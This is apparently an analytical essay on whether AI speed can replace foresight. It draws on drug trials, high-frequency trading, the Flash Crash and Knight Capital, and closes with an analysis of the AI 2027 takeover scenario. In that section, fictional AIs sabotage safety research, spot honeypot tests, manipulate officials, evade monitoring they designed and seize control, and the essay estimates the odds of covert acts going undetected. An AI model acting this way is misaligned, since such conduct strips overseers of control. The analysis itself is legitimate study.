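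Amodei thinks intelligence can do a great deal within those limits. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. They were missing an idea rather than an experiment. He also expects intelligence to provide ways around the slow steps over time, such as new laboratory tests that replace animal studies.

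In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that such minds would treat waiting as the main problem and work to reduce it, as the Human Genome Project did when new methods let it map most of the genome in its last two years. They say a fast thinker could learn more from existing data, find quicker tests, run many tests at once or skip some altogether. They conclude that the need for experiments is a much weaker limit than it seems.

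Both sides therefore agree that slow experiments limit what a fast agent can do. They disagree about how many of those experiments thinking can replace, and the case of rentosertib offers a rough check of each proposed substitute.

#### Using existing data and simulation

The choice of TNIK supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because software found the clues in published data without a new experiment. Insilico Medicine (2026) also reports that its programmes typically need only 60 to 200 molecules each.

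However, choosing a plausible target is easier than knowing that it will help patients. Ren and colleagues tested their software by training it on data from before a cutoff date and checking whether it predicted which targets drug companies later took up. This test is quick, but it measures which targets interested companies rather than whether those targets help patients, and more than 90 per cent of drugs fail in human trials.

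Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915 and famously tested during a solar eclipse in 1919. They argue that a careful reasoner need not have waited for the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein's theory gave an exact prediction from a few equations. Biologists have no comparable theory of the lung, and nobody had yet blocked TNIK in patients for a year, so there were no records of the effects. A simulation accurate enough to replace the trial may be possible one day, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against real trials.

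#### Faster measurements

Doctors most want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer, but finding out takes years, so they also use surrogate measures, which give an earlier signal. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the trial divided 71 patients into four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people.

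Similar signals have been wrong before in this disease. In a 12-week trial of 23 patients, lung capacity held roughly steady in those taking the drug ziritaxestat and fell in those on the placebo. The developer, Galapagos, then enrolled about 1,300 patients in two Phase 3 trials. It stopped both in 2021, after an independent committee concluded that the benefits no longer justified the risks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that another drug, bexotegrast, also slowed the loss of lung capacity over 12 weeks. Its developer ended a larger trial in 2025 on the advice of a safety committee.

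The best-known failure comes from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A fast agent that adjusted the dose every day to steady the heartbeat would have increased deaths while its feedback showed improvement.

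Some early signals are reliable. The amount of HIV in the blood responds to treatment within weeks and predicts well whether patients stay healthy. After the first large Covid-19 trials, regulators could judge updated boosters largely by the antibodies they produced. In both cases, researchers had already compared the quick measurement with the outcome that mattered. The first comparison takes as long as the slow test, but researchers can then use the quick measurement to test later drugs of the same kind.

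#### More trials and more patients at once

Insilico already runs some work in parallel, such as separate Phase 2a trials in China and the United States, but adding more hospitals would help much more. The Phase 3 trial is expected to need about 50 sites, each enrolling roughly one patient every four months. With 500 sites enrolling at that rate, the company could enroll its 320 patients in under three months and save almost two years.

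Extra patients are a poor substitute for the year of treatment, though. Suppose the drug's benefit builds up steadily, so that after 12 weeks it is 12/52 of its size after a year. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the square of how much smaller the effect is:

(52/12)² ≈ 19

If measurement errors stay the same, a 12-week trial would need about 6,000 patients to be as informative as a year-long trial with 320. Enrolling them at the planned rate of about 12 a month would take roughly 40 years.

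By the same formula, more effective drugs need smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If an AI designed a drug with twice the effect, a trial would need only 80 patients to detect it, and enrolling them would take under seven months instead of 26. The patients would still need a year of treatment if regulators wanted to know whether the benefit lasts.

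Parallel trials work best when the outcome comes quickly. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in hospital patients and counted deaths within 28 days. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and 89 days later its researchers announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Treatments for lung scarring take longer than 28 days to assess.

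#### Skipping tests

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a fast thinker could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever guess is right. A patient cannot safely take ten untested drugs at once, but a company could test them in separate trials. If each drug had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 65 per cent. Ten trials of rentosertib's size would need 3,200 patients, so a shortage of patients would limit the company much as a shortage of chips limits AI researchers.

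Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* describes a plan to discuss a larger and longer Phase 2b trial with regulators, but the company went straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3. This probably saved a year or more. It also means that the first trial to last longer than 12 weeks will decide the drug's future, so the company needs more foresight about dose and long-term effects.

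Trials also test for harm. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment. If 160 patients take the drug in Phase 3 and none has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, or about 7 per cent if only 40 patients take it. An agent that did not care about patients or the law could ignore these risks and skip the trials, but would still have to wait just as long to see whether the drug worked.

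### Faster permission

Regulators have begun to shorten their reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target of one to two months for a review that normally takes 10 to 12. In September 2025 China's regulator introduced a faster route for some innovative drugs, which cuts the time for approving a trial from 60 working days to 30. The FDA also plans to replace many animal tests with computer models and human tissue grown in laboratories, starting with antibody drugs.

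For a drug like rentosertib, the gains would be modest. A two-month review would save four months out of 133, or 3 per cent, and China's faster route would save about six weeks for each trial application. Even if regulators dropped animal tests entirely, the programme would be only nine months shorter. Together, these changes would save less time than the company expects to spend looking for its 320 patients.

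## Electronic markets: fast traders, slow traders and enforced pauses

Drug developers wait years for results, but a trading program on a stock exchange can see a price change, send an order and learn the result in less than a millisecond. Such programs have acted faster than people for about two decades. Electronic markets therefore have the short external delay that the argument from speed requires. But a fast trading agent competes with other fast agents, unlike a plasma controller or a proof-writing agent.

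### Racing to an out-of-date price

Suppose a dealer on the London Stock Exchange offers to buy a share at £10.00 and sell it at £10.02. Share-index prices then jump in Chicago, and everyone can see that the London share is now worth £10.05. The dealer sends a message to withdraw the £10.02 offer, while other traders send orders to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, roughly in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, the buyer gains 3p a share at the dealer's expense. This is called latency arbitrage ("latency" means delay), and it requires speed but no forecast or secret information.

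Ordinary market records don't show these races because they omit failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. It counts a race when at least two participants went for the same offer, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed 29 microseconds to react to the result.

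Shares in the 100 largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only about four pairs a day would have been close enough to count as a race. The first winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. For the average share, races took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of the value traded. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races but had made only 42 per cent of the offers that the winners took, so much of the money came from slower traders. The average race was worth about £2, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all such races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year.

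Light travels three kilometres in ten microseconds, so firms that want to trade first rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own. No trader can remove the delay between cities. Light needs at least 18.6 milliseconds to cover the 5,570 kilometres from New York to London, and about 28 in ordinary glass fibre. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a transatlantic cable built just to save 5 milliseconds. Even with a perfect connection, a program in London acts on New York prices that are 18.6 milliseconds old, about 640 times the fastest reaction time in the London data.

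### Relative speed and Boyd's loop

A trader in a race has to be faster than the other traders, whereas a plasma controller has to be fast compared with the growth of errors in the plasma. An order that takes 100 microseconds beats one that takes 110 and loses to one that takes 90. If every firm pays for new equipment that halves its delay, the same firms win as before.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes its loops faster keeps changing the situation before the other side can respond. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, quotes a historian who compares the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two by the opponent. The slower side should eventually panic as well as fall behind. Boyd wanted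 to trap it in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos" (quoted in Price, 2023).

Boyd's main example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters supposedly shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for each F-86 lost. The MiG could climb and accelerate better, so Boyd credited the F-86's bubble canopy, which gave its pilots a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let them switch manoeuvres sooner. Robinson once accepted this account but now rejects the ratio as wartime propaganda. Later estimates of the overall ratio range from 8.2 to one down to nearly even. One pair of historians puts the ratio at 1.4 to one against two elite Soviet divisions and about nine to one against everyone else. The F-86 had the same canopy and controls against both groups, so the pilots' training and experience probably mattered more. Many MiGs also crashed after going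 into a spin at high speed, or were shot down by Americans waiting above their airfields, and neither kind of loss has much to do with faster decisions.

This removes Boyd's most famous evidence but doesn't refute the idea. The London races are better evidence, because the exchange recorded when each message arrived, and the earlier one won about 96 per cent of the time. Relative speed is also unusually important in these races because all the traders want the same thing, the first to arrive takes it, and the action has its full effect at once.

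Few strategic contests are like that. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) gives the example of a heavy-industry company that builds a new factory. Construction takes years and can't be hidden, so competitors have plenty of time to adapt. If construction takes 36 months, making the decision in a minute instead of two months means the factory opens after 36 months instead of 38. Quick decisions lead to quick results again if the factory can produce new designs every few weeks.

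In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), Daniels doubts that the loop works even for military operations in which many participants act at different paces. A commander who acts at the right moment may do better than one who acts sooner, and haste makes false information more harmful. In *The Weakness of OODA* (2021), Cavanaugh similarly considers speed useful in tactics but only one part of strategy. Boyd later added more feedback loops to the model, but Robinson notes that the simple version is the one that spread.

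### Ten seconds ahead

Winning a race brings so much profit for so little effort at prediction that it may look like knowledge of the market. Aquilina and colleagues measured how much the winners had gained at various times after each race. The table gives averages for the 100 largest companies, with the gain per share in ticks (the smallest steps by which a price can change).

| Time after the race | Gain per share | Gain per race |
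|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.08 ticks | £0.40 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.24 ticks | £1.14 |
| 1 second | 0.39 ticks | £1.72 |
| 10 seconds | 0.48 ticks | £1.95 |
| 100 seconds | 0.51 ticks | £1.82 |

Almost all of the gain appears within ten seconds. By then, the price reflects the news that started the race, so the winner has no further advantage. For smaller companies, the gain levels off after about a minute.

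*The Flash Crash*, a presentation on trading in American share-index futures, describes an equally short horizon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, traded in the direction of a price movement for the first five seconds and against it after ten. They reduced their holdings by about 0.6 per cent every second, a rate that would halve them in about two minutes.

None of this helps to predict prices a year ahead. The average race is worth 0.012 per cent of the share price, whereas a large company's shares can easily move by 20 per cent in a year because of profits, interest rates and future events. A firm can still profit from races without forecasting any of these, because it collects many small gains and sells before long-term changes affect the price. In this respect, speed replaces foresight. But the firm also has to decide whether to build a new microwave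 link, which may take years to pay for itself, and its fast programs don't help with that decision.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report that September. It traces the crash to one large sale on a day when prices were already falling. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies. The firm used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

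High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They do not hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their net holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the market's volume, which the selling program used as an early signal of how much the market could absorb, so the program sold faster. The signal was misleading because few of the trades involved anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

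Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. This triggered an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

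CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The pause began at the lowest price of the day, which supports this, but a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to understand a crash, so many of the new orders probably came from programs too.

The pause also covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling as dealers withdrew their offers, and some orders met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which made them unusually easy to undo, since a completed sale is final in most markets.

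### How stable programs become unstable together

Programs that are safe on their own can cause a crash together, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a program limits its losses by selling whenever the price falls, and each one-point fall makes it sell enough to push the price down another 0.6 points in the next round. If it is the only such program, the falls shrink from 1 point to 0.6 to 0.36 and so on, adding up to 2.5 points. Its owner could test it and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

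If a second firm runs the same program, both firms react to every fall, so each fall is 1.2 times as large as the one before. After 20 rounds the price has dropped by about 225 points. If each round takes ten milliseconds, the whole drop takes a fifth of a second.

Making the programs faster does not prevent the crash. A small fall grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 5.5 rounds, so the error growth time is 55 milliseconds with ten-millisecond rounds and 5.5 milliseconds with one-millisecond rounds. A faster controller helps in a tokamak because physics determines how fast errors grow, so the controller can make more corrections in that time. In this market, errors grow faster as the programs speed up, because the programs' own reactions determine the growth rate. Either firm could prevent the crash by reacting less strongly, but it would have to anticipate the other firm's program to know that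 this was necessary. Such crashes are rare because real markets usually also contain buyers who step in when prices look cheap.

Johnson and colleagues propose another way for fast programs to destabilise a market. In their model, traders choose among 2^(*m* + 1) strategies, each based on the last *m* price movements. When *m* is ten, 100 traders have 2,048 strategies and seldom pick the same one. Very fast programs have time to consider only a few movements. When *m* is three, there are just 16 strategies, so about six traders share each one and tend to buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders rather than to its square root.

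Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten steps in the same direction. Events shorter than about a second, which is roughly when people become too slow to react, had a different pattern of sizes from longer ones.

These jumps may have a simpler cause: traders cancel their offers and leave a gap in prices, which one ordinary order then crosses. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied similar events in 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Often a single jump in the quoted price was nearly as large as the whole event, and the largest jumps tended to follow very little trading, which suggests that cancelled offers had left a gap. Human traders can leave such gaps too.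 The rise between the two years is weak evidence of growing instability, since 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on one day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Sub-second jumps are therefore doubtful evidence that fast programs destabilise one another. The Flash Crash is stronger evidence, because investigators could see who was trading with whom.

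The same problem could arise outside markets. Daniels cites a 2020 war game by the research organisation RAND in which machine-speed decisions led to faster escalation, and the machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. War game results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions, but an unintended war would be far harder to reverse than a bad trade.

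### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A fast program can also do great damage without any rival reacting to it. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new customer orders switched it on.

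The old function split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function. It therefore kept sending orders regardless of how many had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the part that was sending them.

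Staff could not correct the error nearly as quickly as the program repeated it. The system had begun sending automatic emails about a problem an hour and a half before the market opened, but staff did not normally treat these emails as warnings. Once trading began, technicians tried to fix the fault while the system was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

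A simple automatic limit would probably have worked better. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit might have stopped the program almost at once.

### Delays set by rule

Exchanges and regulators use deliberate delays to deal with both crashes and races between traders. A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price movement. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, according to the SEC, exchanges proposed pausing trading for five minutes in any of 500 large companies' shares if the price moved by more than 10 per cent in five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the five-second futures pause had worked well but could be too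 short after important news.

Longer pauses help if they bring in buyers, but their record is mixed. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and the halts made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a nationwide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell before the market hit the limit, so the rule may have sped up the falls it was meant to stop.

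A speed bump briefly delays orders to prevent latency arbitrage. The American exchange IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a long coil of fibre. During the delay, it updates certain offers that follow prices elsewhere, so a fast trader's order arrives too late to exploit them. The effect depends on who has to wait and what can continue in the meantime, as with the proposed waits between AI models.

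A delay on one exchange can shift the problem to another. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, studied a Canadian exchange that delayed most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted some dealers. The dealers there lost less to better-informed traders, but trading costs rose across the market. Removing the fastest firms' advantage all at once seems to work better. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used rain as a natural experiment, because it disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York that give those firms their lead. Trading costs fell when the links failed.

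A batch auction goes further by collecting orders for a short period and executing them together at a single price. If the period is a tenth of a second, a trader who is ten microseconds faster benefits only when news arrives in the last ten microseconds or so, about one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, traders have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage in this way would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They derived this figure from the size of the race profits, assuming that dealers would pass on all their savings through better prices.

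### AI agents as traders

The leading AI agents of 2026 would be the slow traders in a latency race. In the games that Tang and colleagues tested, these agents took about three seconds or more to choose an action, 100,000 times as long as the fastest reaction in London in 2015. An agent could write a fast program to trade for it, as Astra did with the rotating keyboard. The agent would then have to foresee how other programs might respond, because it would be too slow to step in during a half-second crash.

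AI traders may also create problems that have little to do with speed. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that learned by trial and error. The programs did not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. A speed bump would not obviously prevent this, since none of the programs gained by trading first.

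The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It adds that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Some existing safeguards do not depend on understanding how such a model decides. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose the trade.

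## A takeover scenario: counting the corrections an AI would get

Brokers can limit a trading program because every order has to pass through them. An AI that sought power over governments would face the people who set such limits, and they could also switch it off. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues describe how an AI might succeed anyway. Their account of what happens after AI research is automated includes enough dates to estimate how often the AI could correct its course at each stage.

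Since November 2025, AI 2027 has included a note that its authors do not know exactly when companies will build an AI with general human-level ability. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The counts below depend on the intervals between events, so they would be much the same if the story began in 2030.

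### A plan with the details left open

By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person and has goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs of these goals. For example, Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In one ending, people slow down and stay in control. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the AI eventually takes over.

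Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats, with "details to be figured out along the way". That phrase sums up the argument from speed, in which fast feedback replaces foresight. Barak and Edelman doubt that strategic foresight would give an AI much advantage over people, but Agent-5 starts with hardly any strategy. It can measure its progress by how many officials consult it, how many decisions it is allowed to make alone and, later, how many robots it directs.

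The scenario supplies the stages in the table. The delays are estimates, based on how long such decisions and building projects usually take.

| Stage | External delay in one loop | Early signal | Adjustment cost | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over government, from November 2027 | A day for an official's reaction, weeks for a committee's decision | Requests for advice, new permissions | Low for bad advice, very high for an exposed lie | OpenBrain, officials, journalists |
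| Special economic zones, 2028 | Weeks to months for permission | Draft rules, investors' interest | Moderate | Legislatures, courts, local residents |
| Robot factories, 2028 to 2030 | Months to years of building | Output of the first production lines | High once building starts | Workers, suppliers, rival states |
| Seizure of control, mid-2030 | Hours | None that is reliable | No second attempt | Anyone the AI does not yet control |

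### Eight months of conversation

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By December, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders can talk to it directly, and most people with access do so for hours every day. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

If an official talks to Agent-5 once a day, it gets about 240 rounds of feedback from that person in eight months. In the scenario, Agent-5 works at 100 times human speed, so the 22 hours between two sessions give it about 92 days of thinking time. It can use that time to prepare for the next conversation, but not to get more conversations. If a committee meets monthly, Agent-5 can see its reactions only eight times in the same period.

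Agent-5 can also hold a thousand such conversations at once and try on one official what worked on another. It would soon know a lot about officials in general, though not how a particular senator will vote next month. AI 2027 does not assume that Agent-5 can talk anybody into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe that it is safe and are afraid of falling behind China. If so, this stage needs little foresight.

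Some reactions take much longer to appear. A minister who seems friendly may have private doubts and act on them months later. Before the seizure of control, an AI that wanted to know how US voters would respond to mass unemployment would get only one national test, the election of November 2028.

People can also falsify an AI's feedback on purpose, which a fusion plasma cannot do, however hard it is to control. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team sets up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. In one, the team tells the AI that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. Agent-4 recognises the tests because they are shorter and simpler than its real work. If the team made them more convincing, any opportunity might be a test, and the AI could find out only by acting on it.

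### Secret experiments are risky

An AI with a hidden plan can learn what works from each secret act, but each act may also give the plan away. The plasma controller and the proof-writing agents do not have this problem. Suppose people have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each act, independent of the others. The formula for an agent's chance of avoiding a fatal error over many steps then also gives the chance that every act stays secret.

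| Secret acts | Chance that people notice none of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5. If every copy committed one secret act, the collective would have even odds of keeping them all secret only if people had less than about a one in 580,000 chance of noticing each act. So the many quick actions that help an agent elsewhere make it more likely to be caught here.

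Independence means that detecting one act does not change the chance of detecting the next. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitoring system cannot detect a certain kind of act, and otherwise it detects 0.2 per cent of such acts. The average detection rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that 10,000 acts all go undetected rises from almost nothing to 50 per cent. In the scenario, Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system, so it has a good idea of what the system cannot detect.

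But small clues can add up. OpenBrain's researchers could have explained away each oddity in Agent-4's behaviour, but together the oddities formed a pattern. If growing suspicion doubled people's chance of noticing an act after every thousand acts, the probability that 3,000 acts would all stay secret would be less than 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the chance of noticing stayed constant.

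Agent-5 deals with this by mostly obeying the rules. It considers crimes such as blackmail only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. Giving advice, lobbying and designing products need no secrecy, so the formula does not apply to most of what it does. But caution also deprives it of feedback. An AI that has never tried to disable a shutdown system must predict what will happen when it does, possibly years ahead. Secrecy therefore lengthens the effective horizon for the steps that people would try hardest to stop.

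Even discovery is not always fatal. People do catch Agent-4, and then six of the ten committee members vote to carry on.

### From special zones to robot factories

During 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where the AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Agent-5 instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. "AI 2027" estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy.

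Forethought's *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar doubling time, but after a longer first stage. In that stage, AI directs human workers, which could make them about twice as productive, make organisations run about three times better, and double the number of people doing manual work. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold over a few years. Robot factories would then take over the work and could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology.

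In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews the researcher Damon Binder, who arrives at roughly annual doubling by another method. Economists' input–output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. Binder uses them to work out how long an economy would take to reproduce its own equipment if labour were free, and gets about a year even with heavy regulation. Someone who reposted the interview objected that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. A doubling time also doesn't show how soon the first factories could open, but some recent projects give an idea of that.

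| Project | Building time | How many could follow one another in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsdale battery, South Australia (2017) | Under 100 days | 7 |
| xAI's first data centre in Memphis (2024) | 122 days | 5 |
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai (2019) | About 12 months to the first deliveries | 2 |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona (2021 to 2024) | About 3½ years | None |
| Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor, Georgia (2013 to 2023) | About 10 years | None |

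The differences support the view that an agent can choose a route made of short feedback loops. One that needed electricity quickly would buy batteries, solar panels and gas turbines instead of building reactors. xAI did something similar by putting its computers in an existing factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines to supplement the grid. Special zones could shorten the loops further. TSMC's chief executive has said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because of permits. But a faster planner or a friendlier government wouldn't shorten the 28 days that engineers usually allow for concrete to reach its design strength.

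Chips are the hardest part to get quickly. An AI could run on existing chips, but if it needed a new chip plant and chose the wrong design, it would probably not find out until the scenario had ended.

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is also a very large number. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output across all types of robot doubles about every three years on average. For humanoid robots, the main bottleneck is high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a joint slowly and with force. The current supply of reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output. If the robots in *AI 2027* were all humanoids, the zones would be making 24 times as many as that supply allows and about 700 times as many as companies make now.

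The authors would answer that superintelligent engineers would convert existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War, and would not be limited to humanoids. There would be enough material, since a million robots of 70 kilograms each weigh about as much as 47,000 cars, less than 1 per cent of the world's monthly car production. But wartime production grew more slowly than production does in the scenario. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase in four years. At that rate, one doubling a year, a 700-fold increase would take about nine and a half years. A small industry can grow faster than the economy around it, so that estimate may be too long, but the scenario's timetable still looks several years too short.

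A delay of several years would give people more time to discover a patient AI's plan, though the delay alone would not defeat the AI. Suppose people have a 2 per cent chance each month of discovering the plan and stopping it. The plan then has a 55 per cent chance of surviving 30 months, but only a 9 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Faster thinking therefore cannot make up for the added risk from slow construction, unless the AI has already made sure that nobody will act on what they discover.

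### Five hours, 18 days and 13 years

A fast agent gains most from slow opponents. If it can make one useful move an hour and a government takes a month to respond, the agent can make about 720 moves before the response. But governments can respond much faster than that.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely. Later that week, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. AP published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) at 10:36 that evening. Xinhua's *Anthropic says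 U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June.

UN talks on autonomous weapons are at the other extreme. They have lasted 13 years without producing binding rules.

| Response | Time | Moves available at one an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables two models after the order | About 5 hours | 5 |
| The government lifts the order | 18 days | 432 |
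| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 years so far | About 114,000 |

The June order was quick because one government already had the legal power it needed, and one company controlled the models and obeyed. The UN talks need agreement among states that want different things, including some that are developing the weapons. An AI that ran on one company's servers would face a response like the June order. If it had copied itself to several countries, stopping it would require something closer to the UN talks.

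A quick response can still be a poor correction. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. As far as the company could tell, the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted its order after a Commerce Department review. Since the models could go back online, acting on thin evidence was fairly easy to undo. That makes early action more attractive to governments, even if they are sometimes wrong.

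The order also fits a prediction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. He argued that governments would come under intense pressure to step in once AI became good at hacking, perhaps before it could help make biological weapons. Some rules would then already be in place when the greater danger arrived.

In software security, defenders also speed up. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from little more than a rumour, before the public fix was available. Developers have traditionally kept flaws secret while fixing them, but this no longer works if a hint is enough to find the flaw. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

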